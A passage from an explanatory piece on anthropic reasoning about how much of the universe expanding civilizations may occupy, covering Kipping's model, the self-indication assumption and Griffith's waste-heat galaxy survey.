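Even with that assumption, Kipping acknowledges that our existence may be weak evidence. In a large enough universe that is 99.9 per cent infected, some regions would still be empty, and observers would arise only there. On one approach, we should expect to find ourselves in such a region however much of the universe is infected. Another approach, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses that predict more observers. If the rate at which observers arise is proportional to $\lambda$, their number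 is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$, where $k$ is a constant. This is largest when $k\lambda = 1$, with 63 per cent of the universe infected. Philosophers have not agreed on which approach is right, so it is unclear how strong Kipping's limit is.

Waste heat could provide evidence that doesn't depend on that question. If infected galaxies turned most of their starlight into heat and the universe were half infected, Griffith's survey should have found many such galaxies, unless we live in a very large empty region. But this argument relies on Dyson's assumption that whatever spreads also uses a lot of energy, which Kipping's model does not require.
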